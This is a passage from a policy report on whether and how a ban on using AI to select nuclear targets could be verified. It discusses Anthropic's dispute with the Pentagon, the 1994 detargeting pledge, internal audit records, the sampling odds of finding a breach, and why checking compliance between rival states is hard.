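In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, named two exceptions to military use of Claude, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He defined the second as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate "selecting and engaging targets". That definition does not cover software that proposes nuclear targets for an officer to approve. Amodei also listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that the company's terms also barred "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, which might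 have covered targeting, but Amodei's statement mentions only the two exceptions.

The Pentagon objected to any such exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

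OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. So even if Anthropic had refused to let Claude work on nuclear targets, the military could have asked another company.

Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Her order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought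 Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge didn't think a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law was meant to address.

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. If the September ruling stands, a company that wants to add a nuclear targeting clause will have to weigh the risk of losing more than one contract.

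Contract terms are a weak way to keep AI out of nuclear targeting while the Pentagon has several suppliers and can run some models without any supplier's permission. They would be stronger if Congress first made it illegal to select nuclear targets with AI. Hegseth's order requires contracts to allow any lawful use, so that language would no longer cover selecting nuclear targets with AI, and the Pentagon couldn't get around the law by changing suppliers.

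## How compliance could be checked

Kimball's speech proposes a freeze on the number of strategic launchers, which would be much easier to check than his other proposal, the clause on targets. The freeze would apply to the five nuclear weapon states recognized by the NPT. By Kimball's count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550 (including empty silos), and Britain and France have about 96 between them. He expects states to be able to check a freeze fairly easily from a distance, with their own intelligence, but he suggests no method for checking the clause on targets.

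### Why launchers are easier to check than software

Compliance would be harder to check for target-selection software than for a missile silo, which takes months to build and which satellites can photograph. The software runs on a classified network that foreigners never see. An engineer can copy it in minutes, so deleting it in front of an inspector proves little, and a staff that had stopped using it could start again the same day. It may also be almost identical to software that the rule allows, because a program that ranks targets for conventional strikes could rank nuclear targets if given different files.

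The finished target list would not help an inspector either, because its places, aimpoints and weapons would look the same whether officers or a program had chosen them.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), a War on the Rocks article, Mark Daley asks four questions about checking compliance with a limit on AI. The table applies them to Kimball's two proposals. The answers are this report's judgments, not Daley's.

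| Question | Freeze on launchers | No AI in target selection |
|---|---|---|
| What must inspectors observe? | Silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers | How a staff made its list |
| Who must reveal it? | Mostly nobody, since satellites can see a lot | The planning staff |
| What else would inspectors learn? | Some details of bases and missiles | Targets, gaps in the plan, intelligence sources |
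| Would they find a breach in time? | Probably, since building launchers is slow | Probably not in a crisis |

### Lin's argument and a reply to it

Even inspectors with unusually good access might be unable to verify compliance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin points out that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and that a determined state could easily disguise what the code is for. An inspector who found a program that sorts 3,000 places by score might not be able to tell whether it was ranking targets or scheduling fuel deliveries. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

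He adds that a state would have to gain more from an agreement than it lost by giving up useful civilian and military AI. That objection is weaker against a ban limited to nuclear target selection, because a state could keep almost all of its other AI. But a narrow ban is harder to check, since it leaves a lot of similar software legal.

Lin's conclusion is about relying on a rival's promise. He also thinks states can reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint, which supports a reply to his argument. If AI would put wrong targets in the American plan, the United States benefits from keeping it out whatever Russia does. Even a rule that no foreigner can check could require engineers to leave learned rankings out of the new planning system, officers to practice without them, and procurement officials not to buy them. After ten years under such a rule, the staff would find it harder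 to start using AI overnight.

The reply works only if a government wants to follow the rule. A government that signed mainly to restrain its rivals would have little reason to make its own staff follow it, particularly in a war.

### The 1994 pledge to stop aiming missiles

The United States and Russia have made an unverifiable promise about nuclear targeting before. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by 30 May they would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries on a day-to-day basis. American land-based missiles that needed a target setting were aimed at the open ocean.

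They did not promise to remove any targets from their war plans. Strategic Command expected that it could restore its missiles' wartime targets within minutes, and Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that commanders could do it in seconds.

The pledge did not provide for inspections, and it is hard to see how they could have worked. The target settings were data inside a missile's guidance computer. To read them, a rival's inspectors would have needed access to one of the most secret parts of the weapon, and a crew could have changed the settings as soon as the inspectors left. Clinton often told audiences that no Russian missiles were aimed at American children, but he was relying solely on Russia's assurance.

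Supporters hoped the pledge would make an accidental launch less deadly, because the missile would land in the sea. They also saw it as a sign that the Cold War was over. The safety benefit was doubtful for Russian missiles because, according to Blair and his co-authors, one launched by accident without a target setting would have switched back to its wartime target.

The pledge had a small political benefit. Other nuclear powers made similar promises, and in January 2022 all five NPT nuclear weapon states reaffirmed that none of their weapons were targeted at one another or at anyone else. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and made nuclear threats during the war. The pledge had lasted for 28 years, partly because it was so easy to keep.

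A ban on AI in target selection could have more effect in peacetime, because it would change planners' daily work. In a war, it could be almost as easy to reverse as the 1994 pledge if the software were already on a nearby network.

### Checks a state can run on itself

A government can inspect its own planning staff without revealing anything to a rival. The most useful evidence would be a record of who proposed each target, when, from what information and with what software. The network should create these records automatically, since an officer could otherwise copy a program's suggestion and enter it under his own name. Even an automatic record would miss a suggestion he had read on another computer.

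Auditors could then check a sample of the records. Suppose a plan has 3,000 targets and banned software proposed 30 of them. If auditors choose 100 targets at random and always recognize a breach, they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. With 300 targets, the chance is about 96 percent. But if the records are so poor that auditors recognize only half of the breaches they examine, the chance with 100 targets falls to about 40 percent.

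If the nuclear plan were kept on a separate network, auditors could look for a cable, a wireless link or a log of files copied from a portable drive, which is easier than working out what a piece of code is for. They would also have to examine authorized software updates, which need no outside connection.

Tests could show whether the software that a rule still allows is safe to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes three kinds for AI in nuclear operations:

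- Testers would measure how often a model invents information, under realistic conditions and with data like the data it would really use, some of which may be secret.
- Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that testers could see how much they defer to it.
- Specialists would attack the system to see how both the software and its operators respond, which is known as red-teaming.

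Auditors may find an officer's approval next to every target, but only a test like the second one can show whether officers still notice errors at the end of a long shift.

Under the Federation's proposal, Strategic Command, two research and weapons agencies and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The chief AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear modernization between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. This would bring in people who understand the software. But Strategic Command would help write and run the tests and would also use the tested systems, so the framework wouldn't replace an outside audit.

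The framework is also meant for judging risk. A targeting program could pass every test and still violate a ban on such programs. The proposal doesn't cover target selection, so someone would have to add a simpler check for whether banned software is present.

Kimball wants independent audits, but auditors would have difficulty getting access to the war plan. GAO is the obvious American auditor, but it had to write both its targeting reports without seeing the plan. Auditors who see only briefings can check very little beyond what officials say about the rule. Congress could require the Pentagon to give a few cleared auditors the records for a random sample of targets rather than the whole plan.

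Those auditors could report to the armed services committees in a classified document with a short public summary. A useful report would give the number of targets added since the last one, how many were in files that learned software had helped to prepare, what exceptions planners had used and what breaches the auditors had found. Legislators would learn almost nothing from a general assurance that a human remains in the loop. They would also need to ask what happened after a breach, because busy planners may soon stop following a rule if breaking it has no consequences.

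The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new review of its nuclear systems that takes AI into account. Each government would look for ways its own systems could fail. The review could cover target planning, and no state would have to wait for a rival to agree. But legislatures and auditors have much less power in some nuclear-armed states than in others, so in those states the review could be a formality.

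### Checks between rivals

Compliance is harder to check between rivals, because the information that would show it could also help an enemy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this trade-off in arms control and argues that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreements easier. War on the Rocks applies the same concern to AI, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

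A ban on AI in nuclear target selection would be among the hardest to check. If the United States showed Chinese inspectors the evidence behind its target list, China would learn which of its missile shelters American intelligence had found, and could move the missiles. Without that evidence, the inspectors couldn't tell whether people or AI had chosen the targets.

Under Kimball's much less intrusive proposal, nuclear-armed states would give a standing group of governmental experts regular reports on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and control and on how they reduce the risks. The group would also discuss further limits. Kimball wants separate technical talks on "firebreaks".

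Other governments could not check most of the statements in such reports, but the reports could still be useful. Officials would have to agree on an answer before reporting it, and a later leak could show that it was false. Experts could also ask why a state that reported no AI in target selection was paying a contractor for target rankings produced by machine learning.

A common reporting form would be hard to write because, as Shanahan notes, no other nuclear state organizes its nuclear decisions exactly as the United States does. A question about "Strategic Command's planning software" has no direct equivalent in Pakistan. It would be better to ask who adds a target to the list and what software that person may use.

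For further discussion of his proposal, including the clause on targets, Kimball refers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's article *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control* (*Arms Control Today*, December 2025).

States could reveal some of their procedures without revealing their targets. For example, American officers could show Chinese experts the steps for adding an invented target to an invented plan. If China did the same, each side would learn what the other meant by human control, but not whether the other followed the same steps with real targets.

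Cryptography might help a little more. A state could run each target record through a program that produces a short code, and give its rival only the code. The program would mix in a secret random number so that the rival could not work out the record from the code. If the state later agreed to reveal a record, perhaps for a target it no longer cared about, the rival could confirm that nobody had altered it since the state handed over the code. But the code can't show that the record was true when it was made, so a record would pass the check even if an officer had falsely written "proposed by a human" next to a machine's suggestion.

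Much of the research on verifying AI agreements addresses problems other than AI in nuclear targeting. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Lin cites, focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking such development might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. Large collections of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

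Selecting targets takes far less computing than a large data center provides. If 3,000 target files have five pages each, one server that reads ten pages a second would get through all 15,000 pages in 25 minutes. Inspectors who could find every large data center in a country might still miss that server.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification. He warns against planning for the worst case, stresses definitions, recommends doing the technical work before a political opening appears, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. His warning about worst cases is a fair challenge to Lin, whose argument depends on the cheat being determined. Inside a military, most breaches would probably come from hurried staff, and ordinary records might catch them. Between rivals, even a careless cheat might go unnoticed, because each side can see so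 little of what the other does.

Governments have barely started working out how to check compliance. In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* reported that no talks were under way on how to put human control into practice or enforce it. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen two months later could change that.

In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania center, doubts that states can rebuild the old treaty system among three nuclear "peers", but thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. A promise about target selection could be one of them, though it might be easy to accept because nobody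 could check it.

### Signs of a breach

The table gives four ways in which a state might break the rule, and the evidence each might leave.

| Breach | What insiders might see | What a rival might see |
|---|---|---|
| An officer copies a chatbot's list into the plan | 200 new entries in an hour, with similar wording | Nothing |
| A contractor adds learned rankings in an update | Changed code, test results, an invoice | Perhaps a job advertisement or a budget item |
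| A command connects a conventional targeting system to the nuclear plan | A new data link | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Staff turn on banned software during a war | Log entries, if anyone is still keeping logs | Perhaps attacks on launchers soon after they move |

Everything in the last column has an innocent explanation. The job could be for training, and a quick attack on a launcher could result from a good satellite and an experienced crew. A rival could therefore accuse a state that had kept its promise, and that state could not convincingly prove its innocence. The most reliable outside evidence would probably come from a spy or a whistleblower, as it has for other secret weapons programs.

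### Complying when a rival does not

A state that kept the rule while its rival cheated would mainly lose time against moving targets, as much as 14 minutes in the earlier example of the mobile launcher. The delay would matter most if the state planned to destroy its rival's missiles before they could be fired.

The rival's cheating could also make the complying state's launchers less safe. But that danger would be the same if both states used AI, because using AI to choose targets doesn't hide a state's own missiles.

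A state that discovered another was cheating could drop the rule too. It would catch up faster if it already had similar software for conventional war and officers who knew how to use it. If it found out only during a nuclear war, it might have to choose between working slowly and trusting software that its planners had never practiced with.

The ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent for unverified rules. The United States renounced the weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous program, which Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The United States could still deter an attack during those years because it had other weapons. A state that stopped using AI to select targets would likewise still have its nuclear weapons and people to select their targets.
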